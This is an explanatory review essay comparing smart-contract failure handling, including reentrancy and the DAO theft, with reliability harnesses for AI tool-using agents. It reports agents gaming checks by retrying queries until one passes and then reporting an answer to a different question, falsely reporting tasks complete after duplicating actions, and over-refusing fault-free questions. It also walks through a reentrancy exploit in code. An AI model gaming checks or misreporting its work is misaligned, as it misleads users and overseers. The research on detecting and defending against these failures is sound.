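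A warning alone barely helped, even though the agents evidently noticed it. In tests with an earlier version of the check, they still reported the suspect count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning. Their stated confidence averaged 0.43 after a warning, compared with 1.00 in fault-free runs, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Those answers are less harmful than confident ones, but the grading counted them as wrong.

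Allowing the agents to give no answer made a much larger difference, but the effect varied between models. One model still gave wrong answers 59% of the time, while another gave no wrong answers. Without the check, the same permission had almost no effect (73.3% wrong) because the agents had no reason to use it.

To separate the effect of the evidence from that of the enforcement, Dip and colleagues also had a second language model judge each count, with or without the results of the extra queries.

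| Wrong answers | Judge only advised the agent | Harness blocked what the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Judge did not see the extra queries | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge saw the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

The judge needed the extra queries to detect a bad count, and its verdict changed the answer only if the harness acted on it. SilentGuard, which doesn't call a second model, did slightly better than this combination.

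When agents could still see the rejected count, they often kept sending new queries until one passed the check, then reported that query's count even though it answered a different question. This accounts for about half of the wrong answers under that design. SilentGuard reduces the problem by removing the rejected count and by refusing a count, even a verified one, if its query has fewer conditions than another the agent had sent.

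The visible number may also explain why Dip and colleagues' findings seem to conflict with those of Sethi and colleagues, who concluded that an agent reports a failure honestly once it learns that its tool has failed. Sethi and colleagues' tools returned nothing usable, so the agent would have had to invent a value, whereas Dip and colleagues' agents only had to repeat a plausible number they could already see.

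Stronger models had the same problem. Without a guard, GPT-5.6 Sol gave wrong counts in 89.4% of the faulty runs, more than any of the seven open models. A warning cut this to 11.3% for Sol, but left GPT-5.6 Terra at 53.9% and GPT-5.6 Luna at 63.2%. Withholding left all three at 1.4% or below. The warning also lowered the three models' average accuracy on fault-free questions from 92.1% to 71.8%. With SilentGuard, it was 98.1%. OpenAI has since released successors to all three models.

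### What withholding costs

SilentGuard rarely turns a wrong answer into a right one. In 95.8% of the faulty runs, the user got no count. Some of the withheld counts were correct, because one of the six faults broke the server's handling of "not", which the check relies on, but usually didn't change the count the agent had requested.

The loss looks smaller in a mixture of faulty and fault-free runs. If a quarter of the runs are faulty, agents with SilentGuard answer 67% of the questions, and 3.3% of those answers are wrong. Without a guard, they answer 90%, and 24.6% of those are wrong. Per 100 questions, SilentGuard therefore reduces wrong answers from about 22 to 2 and right answers from about 68 to 65.

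Whether to withhold depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Suppose each right answer scores 1, each wrong one scores −λ, and no answer scores 0. SilentGuard beats an unguarded agent on the faulty runs when

λ > (16.4 − 2.4) / (74.0 − 1.7) ≈ 0.2,

so it is worth using even if a wrong answer does only a fifth as much harm as a right one does good.

Automatic repair is a stronger alternative to SilentGuard. The harness recomputes a suspect count by another method and releases the result if that method passes its own check. On the same six faults, this gave 57.3% right answers and 3.0% wrong ones, so SilentGuard is better only if a wrong answer does more than about 44 times as much harm as a right one does good.

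Repair did much worse on faults that its designers had not anticipated. Dip and colleagues wrote six more faults after finishing SilentGuard and ran the harness on them without a model, for 216 questions in all. Repair released 102 wrong counts, compared with 53 for SilentGuard and 132 for the unguarded API. On these faults, SilentGuard beats repair whenever λ is above about 0.8. Repair also marked 49 of its wrong counts as verified, which gives users less reason to check them.

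All 53 of SilentGuard's wrong counts came from errors that left the counts adding up. In one of the new faults, similar to the last row of the illustrative table, the server matched the stem of a word instead of the whole word, and the check did not detect it. When an API adjusted all its answers to agree with one another, the full check caught only 2.8% of them. Dip and colleagues conclude that no test based only on an API's own answers can do much better. A price feed with no second source has the same limit. The check can also raise a false alarm, for instance when records have missing values or the total changes between queries.

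### Giving the agent somewhere to go

Agents recovered far more often when the rejection message helped them write a working request. In a separate experiment, Dip and colleagues gave the seven open models slightly wrong documentation for nine of the public APIs. Without SilentGuard, the agents gave wrong counts 89.8% of the time and correct counts 3.5% of the time. With it, they gave wrong counts 21.3% of the time and correct counts 69.5% of the time. Nearly all of the improvement came from the harness listing the valid parameter names when it rejected a misnamed filter, which often let the agent correct the query. Results were weaker for services such as NCBI's gene database, where the filter belongs inside a search string and the list of parameters does not show how to write it.

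*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) found something similar for warnings. Its system uses fault-free runs to learn rules about what each tool's results normally look like, such as which fields are present and whether a price is positive. If a result breaks a rule, the system leaves the result in place and adds a note that names the problem and lists other tools the agent could use. On 80 difficult tasks from the ToolMaze benchmark, four models completed 10.9% of the tasks without the notes and 28.1% with them. In a follow-up with two of the models, a note without the list of tools did no better than no note, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 points.

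Panthi and Abdelfattah's warnings probably worked better than Dip and colleagues' plain warning because the agents had another tool to try. When Dip and colleagues added the names of recovery tools to their warning, the rate of wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 37.2%, still far above the rate for withholding. The two studies also measured different things. Panthi and Abdelfattah counted completed tasks, and an agent can complete a task while passing on a wrong value.

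A warning is also the better choice if the check itself is often wrong. A rule learned from a few examples may flag a perfectly good result, and a harness that withholds it then blocks the task. SilentGuard therefore estimates the false-alarm rate of a learned rule as

1 / (n + 2),

where n is the number of fault-free examples in which the rule held. It withholds a result only if this rate is at most 1%, which requires at least 98 examples. No learned rule in its ToolMaze runs had more than 52, so there the harness only warned. Withholding on those rules gave slightly worse results (32.1% of tasks completed, compared with 33.5%).

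Sending a request again works when the fault is temporary. When ToolMaze faults affected only one call, an agent whose harness sent every request twice completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. But the harness also repeated an average of more than two bookings, payments or messages per run, and resending didn't help when an API ignored the same filter every time.

### Blocking an action before it runs

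An agent can sometimes correct a wrong count in a later answer, but it may not be able to restore a cancelled booking. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) placed the check before the tool call. They used simulated airline customer service from the τ²-bench benchmark, in which the agent has a written policy but the tools do not enforce it. The cancellation tool will cancel any existing reservation, even one that the policy says the airline must not cancel, and then report success.

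Reddy and colleagues first looked at how GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, failed without help. In 78% of the failures they observed, no tool had returned an error but the database ended up wrong, which they call a silent wrong state. An operator who read only the tool messages would not have noticed these failures.

They then added four deterministic gates, ordinary code that reads the proposed call and current records before the tool runs. The gates checked whether a reservation was eligible for cancellation, whether a baggage change followed the rules, whether the agent was trying to change the number of passengers, and whether it had read a record before altering it. If a call broke a rule, the gate blocked it and returned the reason to the agent. A contract programmer does much the same with a `require` at the top of a function.

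With the gates, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0% across 50 tasks with five attempts each. A repeat with 15 attempts per task gave nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, succeeding on all five attempts in 26.0% of tasks, up from 8.0%. GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that test.

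In one task, the customer misstates the facts to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. In each setup that Reddy and colleagues tried, agents with the gates handled this correctly in all 16 attempts, while agents without them did so at most once in 16. The gate used the booking record rather than the customer's account.

However, fixed code can be consistently wrong. Reddy and colleagues compared each blocked call with the benchmark's correct solution. All 161 of the cancellation gate's blocks were correct, but only two of the baggage gate's 42 were. Removing the baggage gate from a larger set of five gates raised success by three points, so enforcing the faulty rule was worse than having no rule.

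After a gate blocked a bad action, the agent also still had to find a good one. In another task, the agent ran into the same gate repeatedly and failed all five attempts. The gates brought no benefit in the benchmark's retail tasks, where the tools already enforced the policy. The success rate there fell from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, but it was partly due to a mistake in one gate, which blocked corrected calls that the tool would have accepted.

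### Why asking for a check helped in only one study

A developer might hope to avoid all this by telling the agent to check its results. Three studies tried it, with different outcomes.

| Study | Instruction | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, code executor | Run a different check if the result conflicts with what you know | Wrong result in the final answer | 40.2% | 30.4% |
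| Kraishan, corrupted values | Check briefly after each call whether the result is what you expected | Agent treated the wrong value as a problem | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Dip and colleagues | Check that each response fits the request, and give no count if you cannot confirm it | Wrong count in the final answer | 74.0% | 73.3% |

The results in the first and last rows probably depend on what the model could compare the tool's output with. Yang and colleagues' models could solve most of the arithmetic problems without a tool, so an instruction to check prompted them to use an ability they already had. The gain was smaller with web search, where the models knew fewer of the answers and every new search returned the same falsehood. Dip and colleagues' records were invented, so no model could know the right count, and nothing in the response looked odd.

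This does not fully explain Kraishan's result, because some of his corrupted values contradicted something the agent had already seen. For example, a fuel reading might exceed the tank's capacity, or a list might be missing an item it had contained a moment earlier. Kraishan suggests that an agent in the middle of a long task is busy with its plan, whereas the models in Sun and colleagues' calculator test, which did benefit from a warning, only had to judge one output. He also counted only what the agent wrote, so silently rechecking a value and getting the final answer right would have counted as an improvement in Yang and colleagues' test but not in his. He tried the instruction on only two closely related models, so he could have missed a small benefit.

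Giving the model an exact procedure reduced wrong answers more than asking it to be careful. When Dip and colleagues told the agents to run the count check themselves, the open models' wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 56.2%. The three GPT-5.6 models' wrong answers fell to 4.5%, but their correct answers on fault-free questions also fell, from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they refused most of those questions. The harness ran the same check without this drop in accuracy.

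### Does an enforced stop work better than a warning?

The third expectation from the contract record was that an enforced stop works better than a warning. The evidence from agents supports this expectation more strongly than the expectation that ignored failures are common. Dip and colleagues gave agents the same evidence about the same faults and changed only what the harness did with that evidence. Wrong answers fell from 70.1% to 1.7%. The gap between a warning and a stop was large for most of the models they tested, including two of the three GPT-5.6 models.

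A failed check justifies stopping the agent only when the check is reliable. An exact count identity and a correct cancellation rule are reliable enough, but a rule learned from a few dozen examples or a badly written baggage rule is not. Enforcing a check also does more to protect the user from a wrong answer than to help them get a right one, unless the rejection gives the agent another way to finish the task.

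The dice9.win contract already had an enforced stop, and the attacker made money by triggering it. None of the three studies of enforcement and warnings in agents included a person who profits from making a check fail. An agent that holds a customer's order open or issues a refund whenever it cannot verify a payment would give such a person a reason to make verification fail.

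## Ordering checks, record updates and outside calls

A contract can check every result correctly and still lose all its money if it makes an external call before updating its own records. The call hands control to somebody else's code, which can then call back into the contract while those records are out of date. This is called reentrancy. *Reentrancy Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Ressi, Spanò and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that reentrancy attacks have caused about $908.6 million in losses.

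### One debt, paid ten times

Suppose a contract holds 10 ether and owes 1 of them to the caller. Its withdrawal function looks up the debt, pays it and then sets it to zero:

```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = credit[msg.sender];
    require(amount > 0);
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");
    require(ok);
    credit[msg.sender] = 0;
}
```

An ordinary user receives 1 ether and the debt is cleared. An attacker instead makes the request through their own contract. A contract's code runs when it receives ether, and the attacker has written that code to call `withdraw` again.

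| Request | Debt on record | Ether left after the payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |
| ... | 1 | ... |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Each new request arrives during the previous payment, before the function has reached its last line, so the record still shows a debt of 1. Once the contract is empty, the attacker's code stops making requests. The ten unfinished calls then resume one by one, and each sets the debt to zero. The line `require(ok)` doesn't prevent the theft, because every payment succeeded.

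Ressi and colleagues define a contract as vulnerable if such nested calls can bring it to a final state that the same calls could never produce without nesting. Ten separate withdrawals would have paid 1 ether in total, because the first would have reduced the debt to zero.

### The DAO

The best-known victim was The DAO, an investment fund run on Ethereum contracts, whose members voted on what to fund. Members who disagreed could move their share of the ether into a new fund. The function that moved the share also sent the member a payment, and it set the member's balance to zero only afterwards. In June 2016, an attacker joined through a contract that called the function again each time a payment arrived, and moved the same share out repeatedly.

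The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, roughly a third of the fund. Luu and colleagues put the loss at $60 million. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Detecting Reentrancy Vulnerabilities in Complex Smart Contracts*, give $150 million, which is close to what The DAO had raised altogether. (Most of Ethereum's users later agreed to a change in the ledger that reversed the theft.)

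The DAO's payment passed on enough gas for the attacker's contract to call back into the DAO. The small gas allowance of `send` would have blocked this attack, although the same limit made the old king's compensation payment fail in the throne game.

### Checks, then effects, then interactions

The usual remedy is a coding order called checks-effects-interactions. The contract tests its conditions, updates its own records, and only then calls out. For the withdrawal function, this means moving one line:

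```solidity
function withdraw() public {
    uint amount = credit[msg.sender];
    require(amount > 0);                                // check
    credit[msg.sender] = 0;                             // effect
    (bool ok, ) = msg.sender.call{value: amount}("");   // interaction
    require(ok);
}
```

When the attacker's code requests a second payment during the first, the recorded debt is already zero, so the second request reverts. If the attacker's code then reverts too, the first payment fails and the recorded debt is restored. If it ignores the error, the attacker keeps the 1 ether that the contract owed.

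The new order makes the last line more important. Without it, a failed payment costs the user their credit, as in Hacking Distributed's withdrawal function. Order and checking protect different people:

| | Failed payment ignored | Failed payment reverts |
|---|---|---|
| **Pays first** | An attacker can empty the contract, and a user whose payment fails loses the money | An attacker can empty the contract |
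| **Updates records first** | A user whose payment fails loses the money | Neither loss occurs |

Luu and colleagues' sample contract Puzzle shows how this can hurt a user. It offers a reward for solving a computational problem. When somebody submits a correct answer, the contract calls `send` to pay the reward, ignores the return value, stores the answer and closes the contest. If the payment fails, the owner still gets the answer, but the solver isn't paid.

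### What a lock leaves open

Programmers can also forbid callbacks outright with a reentrancy lock, a stored flag that a function sets when it starts and clears when it ends:

```solidity
require(!locked);
locked = true;
// test conditions, update records and pay
locked = false;
```

A second request during the payment reverts because the flag is set. The lock works even if the function pays before updating the credit, but it protects only functions that check the flag. Suppose a second function lets users transfer their credit to somebody else and has no lock. During the payment, the attacker can't withdraw again, but can transfer the same 1 ether of credit to an accomplice, who withdraws it later. Checks-effects-interactions would stop this too, because the contract would have deducted the credit before paying.

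Contracts that share records are harder to protect, since each usually has its own lock. Wang and colleagues describe an attack on 30 August 2021 that cost Cream Finance, a lending service, about $18.8 million. Its borrowing function had a lock but transferred the borrowed tokens before recording the loan. The tokens followed a standard that runs the recipient's code during a transfer, which let the attacker borrow a second time against collateral already pledged for the first loan.

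The fault was hard to see because the check, the transfer and the update were spread over several functions, none of which looked wrong on its own. Wang and colleagues conclude that a lock on one function cannot prevent attacks that cross between contracts.

### A value read halfway through an update

A callback can do harm without changing anything in the contract that made the call. In read-only reentrancy, a third contract reads a value from a source that is partway through an update.

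Suppose an exchange pool holds 100 ether and 100 tokens worth 1 ether each, and has issued 200 shares, so each share is worth 1 ether. An investor cashes in 100 shares. The pool cancels them, sends 50 ether and then sends 50 tokens. While the ether is arriving, the pool still holds 50 ether and all 100 tokens but has only 100 shares outstanding, so a share price calculated at that moment is 1.5 ether. If a lending contract accepts these shares as collateral, the investor's code can use that moment to borrow 50% more than it should.

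The pool did cancel the shares before paying, but it can't hand over two assets at once. Its lock may not help either, because programmers often don't apply it to functions that only read data. Ressi and colleagues list read-only reentrancy among the patterns that checks-effects-interactions does not fully cover. The lending contract can guard against it by checking whether the pool's lock is on before using the price, if the pool lets other contracts read the lock.

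The lending service dForce lost about $3.65 million to an attack of this kind in February 2023. Its contracts read a price from a pool on the exchange Curve while the pool was still paying out a withdrawal. The attacker returned the money a few days later.

### Before a transaction runs

In all these attacks, the harmful code ran because the victim, or a contract it relied on, had made a call. Nothing else could interfere, because Ethereum transactions take effect one at a time. A programmer who gets the order right around every external call has therefore covered every point where the records could change.

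That protection starts only when the transaction begins to run. After a user sends a transaction, it waits for a place in the next block, which took around 12 seconds when Luu and colleagues wrote. Other transactions can run first and change what the user saw. The owner of Puzzle could watch for a correct answer, then send a transaction that cut the reward to zero and offer a higher fee to have it run first, getting the answer for free. Conditions can also change by accident, such as when a seller changes a price just as a buyer places an order.

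A contract can close this gap by letting the buyer set a maximum price and checking it during the purchase. The check and the purchase are then part of one transaction, so nothing can change between them.

### Between an agent's check and its action

An agent has a gap like this at almost every step. It may read a calendar, spend several seconds deciding what to do, and then book a room that somebody else has taken in the meantime. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

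Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, presented the first study of time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerabilities in agents built on language models. They started from AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test FIDES, and removed the tasks designed for prompt injection and those that needed only one tool call, leaving 66. They marked a task as potentially vulnerable if one call read something and a later call assumed that it had not changed. Fifty-six of the 66 tasks met this criterion, but they did not change anything during a run to see whether the agent would act on old information, so the figure counts only potential vulnerabilities.

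They also tried three defences with GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the request.** A model reworded the user's request to discourage plans with a gap. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the plan.** A program watched for risky pairs of tool calls, which GPT-4o had identified from the tools' descriptions. It caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
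- **Fusing two tools.** The harness ran a risky pair as a single operation, with no thinking in between. In the Slack tasks, the average gap shrank from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, a difference of only two or three tasks if each ran once. It is unclear how the 12% relates to the much larger share of plans that Lilienthal and Hong marked as vulnerable. The shorter gap is the more convincing result, though fusing two calls is only suitable when the model has nothing to decide between them.

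Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, did change the world during the run. They tested ten open-source agents that operate a web browser, using nine pages they had built and five real websites. The pages changed in one of three ways while the agent was choosing its next action:

- **Layout.** A pop-up or advertisement appeared where the agent was about to click.
- **Data.** A value changed. In one task, the agent had to buy a ticket if it cost $600 or less, and the price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had read it.
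- **Expiry.** A one-time password or a timed puzzle ran out.

All ten agents failed when data changed or a time limit expired. Seven also failed when the layout changed. The other three, which select a named page element instead of a point on the screen, clicked the right element or nothing. Selecting an element by name doesn't help when the button is the same but the price beside it has changed.

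Jiang and colleagues then added a check to one of the agents. Ordinary code in the browser recorded changes to the page while the model was processing. If anything relevant had changed by the time the agent was ready to act, the code cancelled the action and alerted the user. Without the check, the agent failed at least once in ten runs of each of the 14 cases, and a warning in the prompt about changing pages made no difference. With the check, the agent did not fail in any of the cases.

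The test counted a cancelled action as a success even though the task was unfinished. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that many pages change for harmless reasons, which would cause unnecessary stops. The check also leaves a gap of about 0.13 seconds before the click, compared with roughly 10 seconds of thinking. To remove this gap, they suggest that browsers accept an action with a condition and carry it out only if the condition still holds. A contract that checks a buyer's maximum price already works this way.

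### When looking again makes things worse

An agent that finds its information out of date could think again, but the world may change while it does. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, studied this problem without an attacker, using simple screen tasks such as clicking on a moving balloon. Agents that always succeeded when the screen waited for them could fail every time when it did not. In some tasks this happened even though their actions arrived before the deadline.

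Chen and Wang compared three ways of handling a change that occurred while the model was thinking. The agent could keep its original action, run the model again on a new screenshot, or let a small program update the click position or typed code just before acting. The table shows successes out of 100 with Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model.

| What changed | Kept the action | Ran the model again | Updated the action |
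|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moved at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon moved at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumped once, then stayed still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Login code changed once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

Running the model again worked when the screen changed once and then stayed still. When the screen kept changing, the extra delay of up to 6.1 seconds could turn a success into a failure. The small program took about a millisecond, but Chen and Wang had to write it for each task. It could only adjust an action, so it could not help when a trading signal reversed and the agent needed to make a new decision.

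It is hard to tell how often such gaps cause trouble in everyday use. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a July 2026 survey, found only two papers on this kind of fault. At least one more exists, *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (2026), which notes that the gap in desktop agents can't be shorter than the model's thinking time. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) attributes 26.3% of the failures it examined to screen evidence that was nonexistent, out of date or not tied to the right target. That figure doesn't separate out-of-date evidence from the other two causes.

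### Tools that call back

The closest counterpart to reentrancy in agents is a tool that calls the model before returning a result. The Model Context Protocol has allowed this since November 2024 under the name "sampling". A server could request text from the client's model during a tool call, and a later addition let the model use tools while generating that text. An agent could then change a file or database that the unfinished call depended on.

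The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) deprecated sampling on 28 July 2026. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should not adopt it. The Model Context Protocol proposal behind the decision says that few clients supported sampling, that it was complicated to build safely, and that it gave attackers a way to inject prompts and extract data. These are design arguments, and the proposal cites no measurements of how agents behaved when tools called back.

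In the new version of the protocol, a tool that needs input ends the call with a result marked `input_required`, and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. The old kind of request fails on a connection that uses the new version because there is no channel to carry it, according to the Model Context Protocol documentation for Python.

This removes the call within a call, but every question now leads to a repeated call. If a tool charges a customer's card and then asks for a delivery address, its programmer must make sure the repeated call doesn't charge the card again. The repeated call may also reach a different copy of the server, which will have no record of the first call unless the repeated one includes that information.

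### Acting twice after a timeout

Agents often repeat an action because a reply has gone missing. A timeout can mean that a payment request never arrived, that the payment went through but the confirmation was lost, or that the service is still processing it. Retrying is right in the first case but pays twice in the other two.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on this problem with Limbo, a set of six simulated services that includes billing, email and software deployment. Each task ended with an instruction to do everything exactly once. Limbo made selected calls fail in twelve ways and recorded everything that took effect. The study covered nine recent models and 25,930 runs.

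When a confirmation was lost, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had taken effect before trying again, and they duplicated it in only 0.5% of runs. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated the action in 56% of runs. They checked, found nothing and sent the request again, and then both requests took effect. When the network delivered one request twice, the action happened twice in 74% of runs. The agent received a normal success message, so it had no reason to check.

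Among the strongest models, the rate of duplicates for requests still on their way ranged from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7, so the choice of model made some difference. But Li also proved that no amount of checking can solve the problem completely. Suppose an agent always finishes the task within time T when its original request has vanished. To do that, it must send the request again within T. Now suppose the request hasn't vanished but takes effect after a delay δ, and that new records take a time λ to become visible. If

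δ > T + λ,

then everything the agent can see until it resends is the same in both situations. It therefore resends in both, and in the second one the action happens twice.

Waiting works reliably only if the agent knows how long to wait. All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still created a duplicate, because the original request took effect after 90 seconds and they had no way to know this. When Li made a harness wait 120 seconds and then check whether the request had taken effect, 99% of runs had the right outcome. When the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour gave the right outcome in only 84% of runs.

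Letting agents look up the outcome of an action could even do harm. They duplicated an action in about 30% of runs with a lookup and in 13% without one. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who always knew the answer in this simulation.

### Giving each action a key

Payment services have long used idempotency keys to keep a repeated request from repeating an action. The caller attaches a unique key to each intended action, and the service performs the action at most once per key. If the same key arrives again, the service returns the original result. This works like zeroing the debt to prevent a repeated withdrawal, because in both cases the second attempt finds a record that the first has already changed.

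In Limbo's original version, few services accepted keys. Li compared it with a version that allowed a key for every action that needed one. The table shows how often four models duplicated an action, in percent.

| What happened to the request | Few services accept keys | All accept keys |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect, but the reply was lost | 9 | 4 |
| Took effect, but the server reported an error | 21 | 6 |
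| Took effect later | 61 | 9 |
| Half of a batch took effect | 25 | 0 |
| Arrived twice | 74 | 7 |

The agents attached a key in 98% of runs without being told to. In the 432 cases where a request took effect late and the agent resent it with its original key, there were no duplicates. The duplicates that did occur came from agents that had sent the first request without a key or had made up a new key for the second.

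Many programs automatically resend a request that times out. When Li added this retry behaviour to the harness, the share of runs with the right outcome fell from 72% to 50%. Agents also rarely noticed what had gone wrong, and reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs in which they had duplicated something.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) report in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* that a wrapper around the tools reduced duplicates in 300 runs with one model and two tasks. The wrapper checks whether the earlier call took effect before it retries, and it uses keys where it can. But they told the agent without the wrapper to retry without checking and to leave out keys, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit. In Li's tests, a similar wrapper prevented duplicates when a reply was lost but not when a request took effect late.

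A key only works if the agent chooses the right one. In *RetryBench*, Liu, Liu and Lu (2026) gave models a single decision to make after a timeout and judged both whether a retry was justified and whether it happened to turn out well. They count a retry as justified if a valid key protects it or if the evidence proves that the original attempt has ended without any effect.

The prompt supplied the valid key and, in most versions, an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra used the valid key in all 40 decisions for every version. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in all 40 when there was no second key, and in 39 when the prompt called the invalid key an "Alternative key string". When the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key", Luna used the valid key 10 times, used the invalid one 11 times and left the problem unresolved 19 times.

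Some of those 11 mistakes would have done no harm, because the original request might really have failed. A test that counted only duplicates would have missed them. Liu and colleagues chose the misleading labels themselves and switched off the models' reasoning, so the results show that wording can matter, but not how often it does in practice.

### Does the right order protect an agent?

The fourth expectation from the contract record was that making an outside call before updating one's own records is dangerous. The DAO and Cream Finance cases leave little doubt about this for contracts. These studies don't test it directly for agents, because none of them compared agents that record an action before taking it with agents that record it afterwards.

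The right order would probably protect an agent less than it protects a contract. Suppose an agent keeps a list of refunds to send. If it marks a refund as sent and then crashes before paying, the customer gets nothing. If it pays first and crashes before marking the list, it may pay again when it restarts. A contract avoids this choice because a revert restores its records. Several research groups are building software that would give agents a similar guarantee.

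The broader lesson about gaps between a check and an action still applies to agents, which are more exposed than contracts because their gaps are longer and more frequent. The measures that worked best put the check next to the action or inside the service that carried it out. An agent's developer can add a last-moment check to a browser, but can't make somebody else's service accept keys. In Limbo's original version, which Li modelled on common industry practice, only the billing service and one social network accepted them.

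## Undoing earlier steps after a failure

When a step fails partway through a task, earlier steps have usually taken effect already. A contract can undo them all with one revert, but an agent has to undo them one at a time and can't undo some of them at all.

### What a revert erases

Suppose a travel agency runs on Ethereum. Its contract records a trip, pays a hotel's contract and an airline's contract, and then checks that the total is within the customer's budget. If the check fails, the revert undoes the trip record, both payments, and whatever the other two contracts recorded when the money arrived. The programmer needs one `require` line and no code for cancelling bookings.

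The revert also erases the contract's logs, which are notices for programs outside the blockchain. If the agency has a program that sends customers an email whenever a completed trip appears in the logs, the program won't send one for the failed trip.

The sender still pays a fee when a transaction fails. *Why did I pay gas fees for a failed transaction?*, a help page from the wallet maker MetaMask, explains that the computers processing transactions have to run the failed ones too. Failing used to cost more because a contract could revert only by running out of gas or executing an invalid instruction, and both used up all the remaining gas without giving a reason. *EIP-140* (Beregszaszi and Mushegian, 2017) proposed an instruction that keeps the unused gas and can return an error message. In its test case, a program writes one value to storage and then reverts. The revert undoes the write,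 but the program still uses 20,024 gas, nearly all of it for the write.

A revert undoes only the changes made during the call that fails. If the agency's contract pays the airline inside a `try`/`catch` and the airline's contract reverts, the trip record and the hotel payment stay. The agency's programmer then has to revert everything or write code to handle a customer who has a hotel but no flight. The `catch` block doesn't handle every failure. According to Solidity's documentation, if the airline's contract succeeds but returns data that the agency's contract cannot decode, the error occurs in the agency's contract, so the whole `try` statement reverts.

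A revert also has to happen before the transaction ends. If the airline cancels the flight the next day, the agency needs a new transaction to get its money back from the hotel, and that works only if the hotel's contract has a refund function.

### How Ethereum reversed The DAO theft

The thefts from The DAO were completed transactions, so no contract could revert them. People who ran Ethereum's software could still agree to change the ledger, but that took weeks of argument. A week after the attack, Szilágyi (2016) remarked in *DAO Wars* on how much debate it took to reach a consensus on something so large.

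The Ethereum Foundation, which maintained much of the software, declined to decide alone. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) announced that an online poll would set the default in Geth, the foundation's main program for running Ethereum, and warned that time was short. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported 87% support for the fork.

*EIP-779* (Detrio, 2017) describes the fork. The developers listed more than 100 accounts connected to The DAO. On 20 July 2016, at block 1,920,000, the new software moved all the ether in those accounts to a refund contract, where members could exchange 100 DAO tokens for 1 ether. The software made this one transfer as an exception and left Ethereum's rules unchanged. The fork did not rewind the ledger, although Morris (2016), in *The Bizarre Fallout of Ethereum’s Epic Fail*, called it a full rollback. The ledger still contains the attacker's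 transactions and everything that other users did in the following weeks.

In *Hard Fork Completed*, published the same day, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2016) reported that the software had moved about 12 million ether and that the refund contract had already repaid about 4.5 million. The amount moved was much larger than the theft because it included ether that volunteer hackers had taken to return it. About 85% of miners, who added new blocks to the ledger, had switched to the new version.

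The refund contract also contained an unchecked `send`, in the function that pays leftover ether to a trustee. This does no harm because the function changes no records, so if the payment fails, the ether stays in the contract and the trustee can try again. The function that refunds ordinary members reverts unless they hand over their tokens and the payment to them succeeds.

Opponents of the fork kept running the old ledger, now called Ethereum Classic, and declared their support for its immutability. Morris reports that they also objected to a conflict of interest, since some influential supporters of the fork had put money into The DAO. Everyone who had held ether before the fork now had coins on both ledgers. A signed payment on one ledger could also be valid on the other, so Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, advised anyone using the old coins to separate them from the new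 ones with a special contract. The theft was not reversed on the old ledger, and in September 2016 the thief still controlled about 5% of its coins, worth around $7 million.

### Booking a holiday without a revert

An agent's tools do not share a ledger that anyone could restore to an earlier state. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. If the booking fails, the agent can get a refund for the flight hold and cancel the hotel for a fee, but it cannot recall the email.

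The refund and the cancellation are compensating actions, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. They are weaker than a revert because somebody has to write each one, and it can cost money or fail. Other people may also have acted on the booking in the meantime. The hotel might have turned away another guest, for instance.

The order of the steps affects how much a failure costs. Suppose the flight is unavailable 10% of the time, the hotel always has a room, and the hotel charges $50 to cancel. An agent that books the hotel first pays an average of $5 per trip in cancellation fees, while one that books the flight first pays none. The email has to come last in either case.

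A developer could put the steps in that order by hand, but an agent often chooses its own steps as it goes. It may also try several plans at once and discard all but one. Atomix handles this by separating the moment when a tool runs from the moment when its effect becomes permanent:

1. The developer writes a short adapter for each tool, which lists what the tool reads and changes, whether its effect is reversible, and how to undo it.
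2. When the agent calls a reversible tool, such as the hotel booking, Atomix runs it immediately. When the agent calls an irreversible one, such as the email, Atomix holds the request and tells the agent that it is in the queue.
3. Once all the calls have returned, the harness seals the transaction, and Atomix accepts no more steps.
4. Atomix waits until earlier work on the same bookings has finished.
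5. If all is well, Atomix sends the email and treats the reservations as final. If a step has failed, it cancels the reservations in reverse order and discards the email.

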